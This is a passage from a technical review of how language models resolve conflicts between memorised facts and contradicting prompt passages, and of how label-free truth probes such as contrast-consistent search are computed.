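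Gemini has the steepest coefficient, although its percentages hardly change. The estimate seems uncertain because it depends on the few questions where Gemini kept its own answer, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to −0.10. The effect is no longer statistically significant if replies that match neither answer are counted as a third outcome.

### Telling the model which source to use

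The experiment compared two instructions on 100 of the questions. When told to answer only from the document and ignore prior knowledge, all five models gave the document's false answer essentially every time. The other instruction asked for the model's own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. With that instruction, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini gave the false answer between 6% and 12% of the time, Llama 51% and DeepSeek 71%.

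This change has the largest effect in the study. Gemini had seemed unable to contradict the passage, but it did so on most questions when the prompt asked it to use its memory and warned it about errors. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the request and the warning, and the warning alone might make the model rely less on the document.

Under the second instruction, every model followed the passage more often on obscure facts than on popular ones. For Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the difference amounts to very few questions. There are 34 obscure questions and 33 popular ones, so 11.8% is four questions and 3.0% is one. The evidence is stronger for DeepSeek, which followed the passage on 26 obscure questions and 13 popular ones, and for Llama, which followed it on 19 and 9.

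### How far to trust the five-model result

The most serious weakness of this single-author preprint is that its main analysis includes questions the models answered incorrectly without a passage. Closed-book accuracy ranged from 40% for DeepSeek to 62% for GPT-5.5. Many of the wrong answers were probably guesses, particularly in the low-popularity group, so ignorance could account for part of the gradient.

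In the single-message version, Llama followed the passage on 83% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. The other models showed no significant difference, but three of them followed the passage on nearly every question in that version, which left little room for one. The preprint gives no such breakdown for the full conversation, where the gradient is clearest. Its regressions also leave out question type, whether the closed-book answer was correct, and the popularity of the substituted answer, all of which the author lists as possible confounders.

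The false sentences also vary in plausibility. In one, an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE is the father of the American senator Rand Paul. In another, the director of *Breaking Bad* is John Farrow, who died decades before the show began. A model is more likely to detect such absurdities when it has learned a lot about the subject. Dropping the 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the passage alone cut its effect size from 0.34 to 0.16, which was still significant. This check is harsh because it removes exactly the facts that are most firmly fixed in Llama's memory.

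Two figures in the preprint need correcting. Its discussion section reports that GPT-5.5 followed the passage 94.6% of the time for the most popular facts, and bases a warning about misinformation on that rate. The results table gives 71.0% for the most popular facts and 94.6% for the least popular. The preprint also credits Longpre and colleagues with finding that seven models ignored the document about 47% of the time, but that figure does not appear in their paper.

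The gradient is still plausible, since four models from different developers show it after giving an answer, and it is large. But its size for facts the models had actually learned remains unclear.

### Thirty-one models and one template

In September 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the world-capitals experiment on 31 models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. They used 47,299 prompts about 218 countries and measured popularity by word frequency in general text. A model supports the original finding if the rank correlation between a country's frequency and the share of memory answers is at least 0.3, and if that share is at least 5 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of countries than for the rarest tenth.

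Seventeen models pass, seven give weak support, six show little or no effect, and one shows a slight effect in the opposite direction. The table shows how much the individual cases differ. "Base" marks a model before post-training, the stage that turns it into an assistant.

| Model | Memory answers, rarest tenth | Memory answers, most frequent tenth | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 18.2% | 80.2% | 0.51 |
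| Qwen3 Base 4B | 2.0% | 65.9% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 Base 14B | 25.3% | 24.0% | −0.02 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.4% | 9.3% | 0.07 |
| Ministral-3 Instruct 14B | 62.6% | 93.4% | −0.04 |

Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations for the Qwen3 models that show no effect, including the largest model they tested. These models were trained on about 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, and may have learned even rarely mentioned countries so well that frequency no longer matters. Alternatively, general word frequency may be a poor estimate of how often each country appeared in Qwen3's training data.

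The second explanation doesn't fit the smaller Qwen3 models well. They reportedly trained on the same amount of data, and the same word frequencies predict their answers very well, with a correlation of 0.68 for both 4-billion-parameter versions. If those frequencies were a bad proxy, they should have predicted these models' answers poorly too. The first explanation fits the 14-billion-parameter base model, which gives memory answers at a middling rate whatever the country. It fits the post-trained version less well, because a model that stores facts firmly ought to resist the passage more, and this one has a flat line because it almost never gives the memory answer.

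Ministral-3 Instruct 14B also counts as flat, but it is near the opposite extreme, answering from memory most of the time. Its share of memory answers rises by 31 percentage points from the rarest tenth of countries to the most frequent, but the share is already 91% in the second-rarest tenth and stays high after that. Popularity seems to matter for this model only among the least-known countries.

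### The wording of the question

Qwen3 14B can recall the capitals. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false sentence fixed and changed how the prompt asked for the answer. With the usual question-and-answer format, the model favored the memory answer on 0% of prompts. The share was 71% when the prompt ended with the unfinished sentence "The capital of X is", and 95% when that sentence began with "Of course".

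The largest effect of wording is 80 percentage points in the abstract but 95 in the body of the paper. The lower figure matches a test on the Pythia models alone, and the higher one is this Qwen3 result from a later comparison of all 31 models. Either way, changing a few words can matter more than the whole range of popularity. The frequency analysis used only the question-and-answer format, so nobody yet knows whether Qwen3 14B would show a gradient with the unfinished sentence, where one could appear.

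The way the false claim is presented also affects whether models follow it. Replacing the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised the share of answers that matched the claim in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. Stating the false sentence twice brought that share to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model. Placing an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised it from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B, but shifted many Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models toward the memorized answer.

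In another variation, the prompt stated that the capital was *not* London. The smallest Pythia model still preferred London to the true capital 97% of the time, about as often as when the prompt stated that it was London. The model seems to have been copying the city it had just seen rather than following the prompt's claim. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the negation cut the preference for the named city from 51% to 9%.

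Post-training doesn't have a consistent effect either. On the capitals, it raised memory answers by an average of 41 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 and lowered them by 10 in Qwen3. To keep the comparison fair, Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text without chat formatting, so the post-trained models might behave differently in ordinary use.

### Facts that change

Popularity may not be the best predictor of whether a model keeps a fact. Marjanović and colleagues built their dataset, DynamicQA, to compare popularity with how often a fact changes. They counted edits to each fact in Wikidata and took 2,500 questions about facts with no edits and 2,495 about facts with several. Another 694 questions cover disputed facts, which they found through reversed edits to controversial Wikipedia articles. For the first two groups, they altered Wikipedia passages to state a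 different answer. They measured the effect on three models with about 7 billion parameters, using a version of Du and colleagues' persuasion score that groups answers by meaning.

A contradicting passage changes a model's answer most easily when the fact is one that never changes. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025), a lecture by a DynamicQA co-author, calls changeability the strongest and most consistent predictor that a model will resist persuasion, ahead of popularity. On this account, a passage would be less likely to change a model's answer about the capital of Palau, which moved in 2006, than about an equally obscure capital that had never moved. This makes it harder to keep a model up to date with retrieved documents, because the facts that need updating are the ones that change.

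It is also odd, since a fact with competing versions should leave the model less sure of any one of them. The way persuasion is measured may partly explain this. The persuasion score records how far the distribution moves, and it can move further when the model starts out certain. If this fully explained the result, semantic entropy should predict the score, but Marjanović and colleagues found that on its own it did not. Their entropy estimates are quite unstable for single questions, though, so the explanation is still possible.

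*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports the opposite ranking. Across its 450 questions, page views and edit counts were uncorrelated (*r* = −0.002). In a regression on all five models that included both, only page views predicted whether the model followed the passage, with a coefficient of −0.918, compared with 0.020 for edits. The page-view coefficient is about 2.3 times the size of those for single models. Using base-10 logarithms in this analysis would produce that ratio, but the preprint doesn't specify the base.

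The preprint's explanation is that the two datasets cover different kinds of fact. PopQA is mostly about directors, authors and genres, which don't change, while DynamicQA includes facts that do. This can be only part of the explanation, because Marjanović and colleagues also drew their unchanging and changing facts from PopQA, selecting the changing ones based on their edits. How the studies count edits may matter more. DynamicQA counts changes to the particular fact, such as Palau's capital, whereas the preprint counts every edit to the subject's Wikidata entry, including new translations of its name. The preprint's author concedes that this could hide a real effect.

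The studies also differ in outcome. One measured how far the probabilities moved, and the other recorded which answer the model gave. A model could therefore keep its answers more often for popular facts and also shift its probabilities less for changeable facts. Popularity looks like the better guide to the model's answer for facts that have stayed the same, but whether it is for facts that have changed is unresolved.

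### When the gradient appears

The model must know the facts being tested, or the results for the least popular ones will measure ignorance. Apart from that, much of the variation between studies depends on whether the setup makes the model answer from the same source, passage or memory, almost every time. Suppose that moving from an obscure fact to a popular one always cuts the odds of following the passage by a factor of six, roughly what a hundredfold increase in page views did for Claude. If the model follows the passage on 50% of the obscure questions, it will follow it on 14% of the popular ones. If it follows the passage on 99.5% of the obscure questions, it will still follow it on 97% of the popular ones. With 150 questions in each group, the second case would produce about one exception among the obscure questions and four among the popular ones.

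A flat result near either limit is therefore weak evidence that popularity has no effect, because an effect could exist but be too small to change the answer. This applies to Claude and GPT-5.5 with the passage alone, and to Qwen3 14B with the question-and-answer format. The strongest evidence against a popularity gradient is the flat result for Qwen3 Base 14B, which was far from both limits.

A model that would otherwise always follow the passage may sometimes keep its remembered answer if it gave that answer earlier in the conversation, if the prompt asks for its own knowledge, or if the contradiction is one bare sentence instead of a fluent or repeated claim. Some phrasings of the question also favour memory. Llama 4 Maverick and most of the Pythia models sometimes keep their remembered answers without any of these conditions. If a model keeps its remembered answer for nearly every fact,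 popularity will make a difference only among the rarest facts.

An ordinary question with a document attached often meets none of these conditions. In that case, most of the recent assistants in the five-model study would tend to accept a false claim about a popular film almost as readily as one about an obscure film. Many models do keep Paris while giving up Ngerulmud, but this depends on the prompt as well as on the two facts.

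## How confidence and the strength of the passage settle the answer

### What an ideal reader would do

A model that gives up a memorised answer when a passage contradicts it has not necessarily made a mistake. The standard for judging this is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For a memory answer *m* and a passage answer *c*, the simplest version uses odds:

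*P*(*m* | passage) / *P*(*c* | passage) = [*P*(*m*) / *P*(*c*)] × [*P*(passage | *m*) / *P*(passage | *c*)].

The first ratio on the right is how strongly the model favoured *m* before reading. The second compares how likely such a passage would be if *m* were true with how likely it would be if *c* were true. Suppose a passage naming Apia as the capital of Palau is nine times as likely to exist if Apia is the capital as it is if Ngerulmud is. The second ratio is then 1/9, or 9 to 1 in favour of Apia.

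For now, assume that *m* and *c* are the only candidates. A model that puts 0.99 on Paris starts with odds of 99 to 1. Dividing by 9 leaves 11 to 1, a probability of 0.92. A model that puts 0.70 on Ngerulmud starts with odds of 7 to 3, and the same division leaves about 0.26 to 1, a probability of 0.21. An ideal reader would therefore keep Paris and give up Ngerulmud after equally strong passages. The break-even point is an initial probability of 0.90 on the remembered answer.

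| Strength of the passage | Paris, held at 0.99 | Ngerulmud, held at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 999 to 1 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

If models are more confident about popular facts, this rule alone makes their answers follow memory more often for popular facts than for obscure ones, unless the passage is so weak or so strong that both kinds of fact get the same result.

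With more than two candidates, the probability the model gives the passage's answer also matters. Suppose that before reading the passage, the model puts 0.70 on Ngerulmud, 0.29 on Koror and 0.001 on Apia. A 9-to-1 passage in favour of Koror would outweigh the initial odds of 2.4 to 1 for Ngerulmud over Koror, but a 9-to-1 passage in favour of Apia would not outweigh odds of 700 to 1. This example holds the strength of the passage fixed, though a careful reader would also consider how likely anyone is to write "Apia" by mistake. An ideal reader should therefore resist implausible claims more than plausible ones, even when it is equally confident in the answer it remembers.

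The rule depends on accurate probabilities. Models tend to be overconfident about obscure facts, so a model that applied the rule using its uncorrected confidence would favor its memory over the context too often. Following the context more readily than the formula recommends could partly correct for that.

### Confidence, distance and fluency

Experiments on the models of 2023 and 2024 found effects in the directions that Bayes' rule predicts. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected more than 1,200 questions with matching passages and changed the answer in each passage. For drugs, news, records and years, they changed numbers by amounts from slight to enormous. For names and locations, they used three levels of change. Models adopted the altered answer less often when they had put more probability on their closed-book answer, and also when the altered answer was further from the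 original.

A trend in the direction Bayes' rule predicts is only weak evidence that a model follows the rule, though. Under the rule, the final log odds equal the starting log odds minus a constant for the strength of the passage. A model that counted only half of its starting confidence would show the same trend, but it would give up many answers it should keep. Wu and colleagues showed that confidence matters, but not that models give it the right weight.

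In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) varied the quality of the passage. Earlier researchers had mostly swapped one name for another, which can leave a passage incoherent. Xie and colleagues instead had a language model write the false passages. One passage claims that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cites the French government's website and a royal palace in the town. Models were highly receptive to false passages that were "coherent and convincing".

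Whether an ideal reader would be equally receptive depends on the passage's source. Detail is good evidence of truth if false passages rarely contain it. But a language model can write a detailed false passage as easily as a true one, and the model reading it cannot visit the website to check it. In a collection that contains generated text, fluency should add little to the strength of a passage.

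Xie and colleagues also reported a strong confirmation bias. When the prompt contained some evidence for the memory answer and some against it, models favoured the memory answer. Part of this preference may follow from Bayes' rule rather than a bias, because two equally strong passages on opposite sides cancel out and leave the model with its starting probability. A model that gave Ngerulmud a probability of 0.70 before reading the passages should still give it 0.70 afterwards, and so should still prefer it.

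### Real documents

The false passages in these studies contradicted answers that were usually right. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues tested the reverse case in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They kept only questions that a model answered wrongly without a passage, then supplied a real document containing the correct answer. For example, if a model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, they would supply a passage about his cholera. Across six sets of questions, Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. In about a fifth of cases, the Llama and Mixtral models switched to a different wrong answer.

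An ideal reader would produce roughly these low rates. Wrong closed-book answers are often guesses, so the starting odds on them were probably low, and the documents were accurate. The prompts also asked for information from the passage. The results provide little evidence about how a model treats a false claim about a fact it knows well.

Models also kept a wrong answer from memory more often when that answer appeared somewhere in the document. This effect was smaller, between 1 and 11 percentage points, and is harder to justify. In one case, the document said that Coldplay headlined a Super Bowl halftime show with Beyoncé as a guest, and the model kept Beyoncé as its answer. When Kortukov and colleagues added the memory answer to the prompt after the words "Unrelated text", the share of wrong answers that Llama 2 kept rose from 1.4% to 12.5% on one set of questions.

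A name with that label provides no evidence, so an ideal reader would ignore it. Some of the increase could come from distraction, since a model might copy any name in that position. Still, the result suggests that a memory too weak to determine the answer by itself can do so once the same name is available to copy.

### Plausible and implausible contradictions

*Task Matters*, published in 2026, tests plausibility on a more recent model, GPT-5.2, and five open ones. Its questions come from datasets in which each question has at least two acceptable answers. The plausible contradiction is a real passage supporting an answer other than the model's own. To make the implausible one, GPT-4o rewrote the passage that supported the model's answer. If a model's answer is that rolling boulders made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible alternative might be the pull of Mars's gravity,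 and the implausible one is an alien dance party.

In one task, models were told to answer from their own knowledge and treat the passage as a distraction. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its belief, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. The last score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among the four answer options.

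That looks much worse than the result for GPT-5.5 in the five-model study, where the model rarely adopted a false sentence when told to use its own knowledge. The passages probably explain much of the difference. A bare sentence about a film director is weak evidence, while these were real passages supporting answers that experts or editors had accepted. A model that switches here disobeys the instruction, but its new answer may be correct. The plausible and implausible passages also differ in authorship, so plausibility alone may not explain the gap between them.

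Memory also affected GPT-5.2's answers when the model was told to use only the passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with its memory.

Models departed most clearly from the ideal when a passage was repeated. In another task, they saw one passage for each side and had to report both answers. In 23.1% of failures, they gave only the contradicting answer. Repeating the contradicting passage raised this to 48.1%, while adding an explanation of why the memory answer was wrong left it at 23.2%. A second copy of the same text adds no evidence, so it should get no weight under Bayes' rule. The models seem to respond to how much text supports an answer as well as to what that text says.

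### Recall and copying inside the network

These results are easier to understand by looking at what happens inside the network. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A common hypothesis is that the feed-forward parts store most memorised facts.

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Palau is Apia. Q: What is the capital of Palau? A:". In recall, feed-forward parts in the early and middle layers add stored associations to the activations at "Palau", and attention heads then carry some of this information to the last token. Meanwhile, other heads find where the same words occurred earlier and copy what came next, which is "Apia". This copying, called induction, needs no knowledge of Palau, so it also works for invented countries.

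Both contributions end up in the same list of activations at the last token, which the final layer turns into a score for every possible next token. The score for "Ngerulmud" minus the score for "Apia" is therefore roughly a sum, with recall adding to it and copying subtracting from it. Bayes' rule also becomes a sum when written in logarithms. For France in the 9-to-1 example it is 4.60 − 2.20 = 2.40, and for Palau it is 0.85 − 2.20 = −1.35. In principle, a network could approximate the ideal by adding the two contributions, if training had given each the right size. It would also count a repeated sentence twice if each occurrence increased the copying contribution.

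Yu and colleagues found some heads that promoted the memory answer and others that promoted the passage answer. They could shift a model between the two answers by scaling the output of a single head. This suggested that memory heads and context heads were cleanly separate.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the division between memory heads and context heads depends on the passage. They switched off individual heads in Gemma and measured how the probabilities of the memory answer and the passage answer changed. Removing one head in layer 9 raised the probability of the passage answer by 0.13 when the contradiction was a single sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 when the contradiction was a coherent paragraph. Two of the four most influential heads reversed in this way. The paper calls all four "context heads", although a head whose removal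 makes the passage answer more likely would more naturally count as a memory head. Li and colleagues conclude that a single head can carry information from both memory and context, and that its effect depends on what earlier layers pass to it.

Interventions also interfere with one another. With a coherent false paragraph in the prompt, Gemma gave the memory answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the most helpful head raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it to only 0.14. To get around this, Li and colleagues run the model twice, saving the outputs of a few selected heads in the first run and adding scaled copies of them in the second. This restored most memory answers, even against coherent paragraphs. The method does not supply the answers, so the model must still have been able to produce them, which suggests that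 a passage can override a memory without erasing it.

Work on much simpler tasks supports the idea of shared machinery. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a strategy based on context competes during training with one that also uses stored weights, and that the two share parts of their circuits.

Entropy neurons, another proposed component, have turned out to matter less. These feed-forward units change how spread out the output probabilities are while barely changing the order of the candidates. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they hold back copying from the passage. The researchers fixed 12 such neurons in the last layer of the model Phi-1.5 at their average values. Of the prompts on which the model had given the memory answer, 0.4% switched to the passage answer, compared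 with 0.2% when the researchers did the same to random neurons. The effect was larger, 2.5% against 0.3%, on prompts where the model had originally given neither answer. Tighidet and colleagues describe the neurons' role as significant, and the effect is statistically significant, but it is so small that something else must settle nearly all of the conflicts.

### Where one answer pulls ahead

Fouilhé and colleagues traced the competition through the layers with a technique called the logit lens. It takes the activations at an intermediate layer and passes them straight to the model's final step, as if the remaining layers did not exist. The result is an estimate of what the model would say if it stopped there. At each layer, they computed the gap

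Δ = log *P*(*c*) − log *P*(*m*)

for the first token of each answer, and averaged it over 500 prompts about capitals. In every family of models, the gap became decisive only in the second half of the network.

The first half may still contain one or both answers. The logit lens detects only information already in the form the final step uses, so a trained probe might find an answer earlier. An average near zero could also hide large gaps in opposite directions, one way for countries like France and the other for countries like Palau. The result does show that the model's preference becomes directly readable late, after recall and copying have had many layers to contribute.

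### How training data sets the balance

Training determines the sizes of those contributions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, using small networks trained from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, a birth city, a university and a field of study. They repeatedly tested whether the networks could recall these facts, whether they could read facts about people they had never encountered, and which source they followed when a passage contradicted their training.

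When each document mentioned a fact only once, the network learned to recall facts but not to read them from a passage, so it answered from memory when the two conflicted. When each document instead contained two differently worded paragraphs about the same person, the network learned to read and later to recall. It consistently followed the passage in conflicts, even when it was confident in its memory. This is reasonable because the first mention of a fact in the training data always matched the second, so copying never failed.

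Kim and colleagues then introduced errors by changing 1% of the facts in the first paragraph. Networks trained on this data still followed the passage at first, but later followed memory instead as their recall improved. Their explanation is that copying from the passage can now be right only 99% of the time, so memory is more reliable once its accuracy exceeds 99%. In Bayesian terms, the errors reduced the strength of a passage from unlimited to about 99 to 1.

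As the networks relied more on memory, they became worse at reading about unfamiliar people, and their accuracy fell to 31.5% by the end of training. Accuracy fell much less, to 84.0%, when some people appeared far more often than others, as in ordinary text, presumably because the networks still needed to read about the rare people.

The uneven data also produced a popularity gradient. For the most frequent 5% of people, the network moved from following the passage to following memory. For the least frequent 5%, it followed the passage throughout, sometimes even for facts it could recall without a passage. This is better causal evidence than any comparison of real countries, because the researchers assigned both the facts and the frequencies, so more frequent people did not tend to have more distinctive names or more plausible answers. Without the 1% of errors, however, the network showed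 little preference for memory at any level of confidence, even when frequencies were uneven.

If passages are right 99% of the time, an ideal reader should keep its remembered answer only when its confidence is above 0.99. Kim and colleagues sorted facts into ten equal bands of confidence and report that the network favored memory more as its confidence grew. That is the right tendency, but if the preference grew steadily across the bands, the network was favoring memory below the 0.99 threshold and keeping many answers that it should have given up.

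Larger models trained on real text show some of the same pattern. Pythia 6.9B mostly followed the passage early in training and its memory later, and by the end it gave the memory answer in 87% of conflicts. Further training on instructions and responses reduced this to 18%. For OLMo 7B, the share fell from 55% to 21%. These results do not show which part of the added data caused these drops, and the 31-model replication found that post-training can shift answers toward either memory or the passage. The cause is clearer in the small networks, where a short round of additional training with more or fewer errors was enough to change how much confidence in a memory kept a network from following the passage instead.

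The shift towards memory may be less orderly than in these experiments. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples with reversed labels, such as positive reviews marked as negative, and tested them at successive points in training. The models often switched between the memorised meaning of the labels and the one in the prompt. On film reviews, small models stuck to the memorised meaning while large ones often adopted the new one. With facts, larger models are usually the ones that favour memory, so a preference for memory over context may not be a single general trait. The length of the training documents could also matter. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) argues that informative context during training shifts learning away from the parameters and towards reliance on context.

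### The layer and token that a readout uses

A truth readout uses activations from one layer at one token, and the competition between memory and passage is at a different stage depending on the layer and token. At the name "Palau", middle layers may contain the recalled answer before it competes with the one copied from the passage. At the last token of the question, the same layers may contain both. Late layers at that token increasingly reflect the answer the model is about to give, so a readout there may do little more than repeat it. The difference *D* between the truth scores for Ngerulmud and Apia could therefore be positive at one layer and negative at another on the same prompt.

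Training can also change where useful information is located. Kim and colleagues found that as the small networks became less able to read from the passage, their attention moved from the passage to the person's name, even for people the networks had never encountered. A readout at a fixed token might therefore follow different sources in two versions of the same model.

The evidence for this is indirect, because the logit lens and the head interventions measure which name a model is about to produce, while a truth readout scores a claim that is already written out. In a contrast pair, the last token is often "Yes" or "No", and by then the model no longer has to choose between Ngerulmud and Apia. It may still compare the claim with its memory, the passage or both, but not necessarily in the same layers where it chooses a name.

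## How label-free truth readouts are computed and which feature they find

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search starts by turning each yes-no question into a contrast pair, with one text ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The researcher runs both texts through the model and records the activations at the last token. Burns and colleagues mostly used the last layer, although middle layers worked better in two of their six models.

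The two texts differ most obviously in their last word, so the next step is to remove its effect. The researcher averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts. Suppose a text's position along some line is 5 if it ends in "Yes" and −5 if it ends in "No", and that being true adds 2 and being false subtracts 2. For the two questions in the table, the "Yes" average is 5 and the "No" average is −5.

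| Question | "Yes" text | "No" text | "Yes" text, adjusted | "No" text, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 7 | −7 | 2 | −2 |
| Are cats reptiles? | 3 | −3 | −2 | 2 |

Before the adjustment, the line separates "Yes" from "No". Afterwards it separates true from false.

This works only if the right answers vary. If "yes" were right every time, the averages would be 7 and −7, and the subtraction would leave nothing. The same problem occurs in a set of conflicts if every question asks about the passage answer ("Is Apia the capital of Palau?"). Every "Yes" then agrees with the passage and contradicts memory, so the subtraction removes both kinds of agreement. Some questions have to name the memory answer instead.

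Results on real activations only partly match this argument. Canavan and colleagues found that label-free probes trained only on wrong maths solutions did about as well as probes trained on a balanced set, or better. Probes trained only on correct solutions did significantly worse, as predicted.

The adjusted activations then go into a linear probe, which gives the "Yes" text a score *p*₊ and the "No" text a score *p*₋, both between 0 and 1. The loss for one pair is

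*L* = [*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋)]² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The first part, the consistency term, is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second part, the confidence term, is small when at least one of the scores is close to 0. The table shows the loss for three pairs of scores on the question "Is Ngerulmud the capital of Palau?"

| Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
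|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The loss needs both terms because a probe could bring the consistency term to zero by giving every text 0.5, and the confidence term close to zero by giving every text a very low score. Training starts from a random direction and adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all the pairs. Burns and colleagues repeat this ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss. The probe's score for a question is the average of *p*₊ and 1 − *p*₋. In the first row that is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, so the answer is "yes".

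Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that this average is above 0.5 exactly when *p*₊ is larger than *p*₋, so the answer depends only on which text lies further along the direction. They also advise against reading the scores as probabilities. They tested UnifiedQA, which has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer. On one dataset, the encoder's activations gave much more confident scores than the decoder's, but their accuracy was 52%, compared with 98% for the decoder's. This suggests that the sign of *D*, the difference between the truth scores of the memory answer and the passage answer, is more informative than its size.

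### The first principal component

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method that has no loss function for consistency. For each pair, it subtracts the adjusted "No" activations from the adjusted "Yes" activations, which gives a list of differences *d*. The first principal component is the direction *v*, of length 1, along which these differences vary most, meaning that

Σ (*v* · *d*)²

is as large as possible. Questions with a positive *v* · *d* get one answer and the rest get the other. The reasoning is that the two texts in a pair are almost identical except that one is true, so the largest difference left after the adjustment should have something to do with truth.

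The principal component works nearly as well as contrast-consistent search. Burns and colleagues report an average accuracy of 70.1% for the principal component and 71.2% for contrast-consistent search, compared with 67.2% for the model's own output probabilities and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Fry and colleagues, using fewer datasets and a partly different set of models, got 73% for the principal component and 71% for contrast-consistent search. Random directions reached 64%. Much of the accuracy must therefore come from the contrast pairs, regardless of the search method.

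The two methods usually find quite different directions. Fry and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.17 between them, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. But Farquhar and colleagues found that the methods gave the same answers more often than would be expected from their accuracies alone.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, offer an explanation. Let *X* and *Y* be the positions of the two adjusted texts along some direction. Their averages are zero, so the variance of the difference is

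Var(*X* − *Y*) = E(*X*²) + E(*Y*²) − 2E(*XY*).

The variance of the differences within pairs grows when the two texts lie far from zero, which favours confident scores, and when they lie on opposite sides of zero, which favours consistent ones. A direction with high variance therefore also tends to have a low loss in contrast-consistent search. Researchers call a feature salient if the activations vary a lot along its direction. Suppose truth shifts the difference within a pair by +2 or −2, and agreement with somebody quoted in the prompt shifts it by +3 or −3. If the two features are unrelated, their variances are 4 and 9, and the principal component lies along the agreement feature.

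### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization, a method that Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, doesn't look for a direction at all. It searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another. Each claim goes into a prompt that ends "I think this Claim is", with "True" or "False" as the label. A complete labelling *D* gets the score

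*U*(*D*) = α Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, all the other labelled claims) − *I*(*D*),

where *x* is a claim, *y* is its label, and *P* is the probability the model gives that label after reading the other claims with theirs. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one question that both have the label "True". The constant α sets the balance between the two parts and usually starts at 50.

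Suppose there are four claims. With the right labels, the model might give each label a probability of 0.9 given the other three labeled claims. The logarithms then add up to −0.42, or −21 after multiplying by 50. Getting one label wrong might cut its probability to 0.2 and the other three to 0.7 each, which brings the multiplied total down to −134. The penalty for a contradiction is very small by comparison, so the algorithm also repairs contradictions directly.

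There are far too many possible labellings to check them all, so the search starts with a few randomly labelled claims, typically eight. It then picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns higher probability given the labels so far, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. To recover from early mistakes, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but does so less often as it goes on. The finished labels can serve as examples in a prompt or as data for fine-tuning.

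On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, this method was 90.9% accurate, compared with 92.0% for fine-tuning on the correct labels and 63.0% for contrast-consistent search. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the figures were 77.0%, 78.1% and 67.0% respectively. Fine-tuning itself may explain part of the method's advantage over contrast-consistent search, which trains only a linear probe and leaves the model unchanged.

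The score rewards any concept that the model can apply consistently, but the method can find only concepts that are already salient to the model. When Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which poem was better, the resulting labels matched that preference no more often than chance.

None of their tests involved a contradicting passage. A model can very easily judge whether a passage states a claim, because it can check the text without recalling anything. Labels based on the passage might therefore be more predictable than labels based on memory, particularly for obscure facts like the capital of Palau, but this is conjecture.

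### Which end means "true"

Label-free methods find a direction but can't determine which end means "true". Reversing a probe's direction turns every score *p* into 1 − *p*. A pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 becomes 0.1 and 0.9, which gives the opposite answer but has the same loss, 0.01. When the two scores don't add up to exactly 1, the original loss slightly favours one end, but only because its confidence term is smaller when scores are low. Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected version without this bias. The two ends of the principal component are equivalent by definition.

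Later evaluations usually follow Burns and colleagues in trying each end of the readout as "true" and reporting the higher accuracy. Fry and colleagues do this, as do Wen and colleagues when they test contrast-consistent search. Canavan and colleagues do the same with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Reporting the higher score guarantees a result of at least 50%, so a readout that is consistently wrong gets the same score as one that is consistently right.

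When every item is a conflict between two answers, memory supports an answer exactly when the passage does not, so reversing a probe that follows memory gives a probe that follows the passage. The two probes are equally consistent and can be equally confident.

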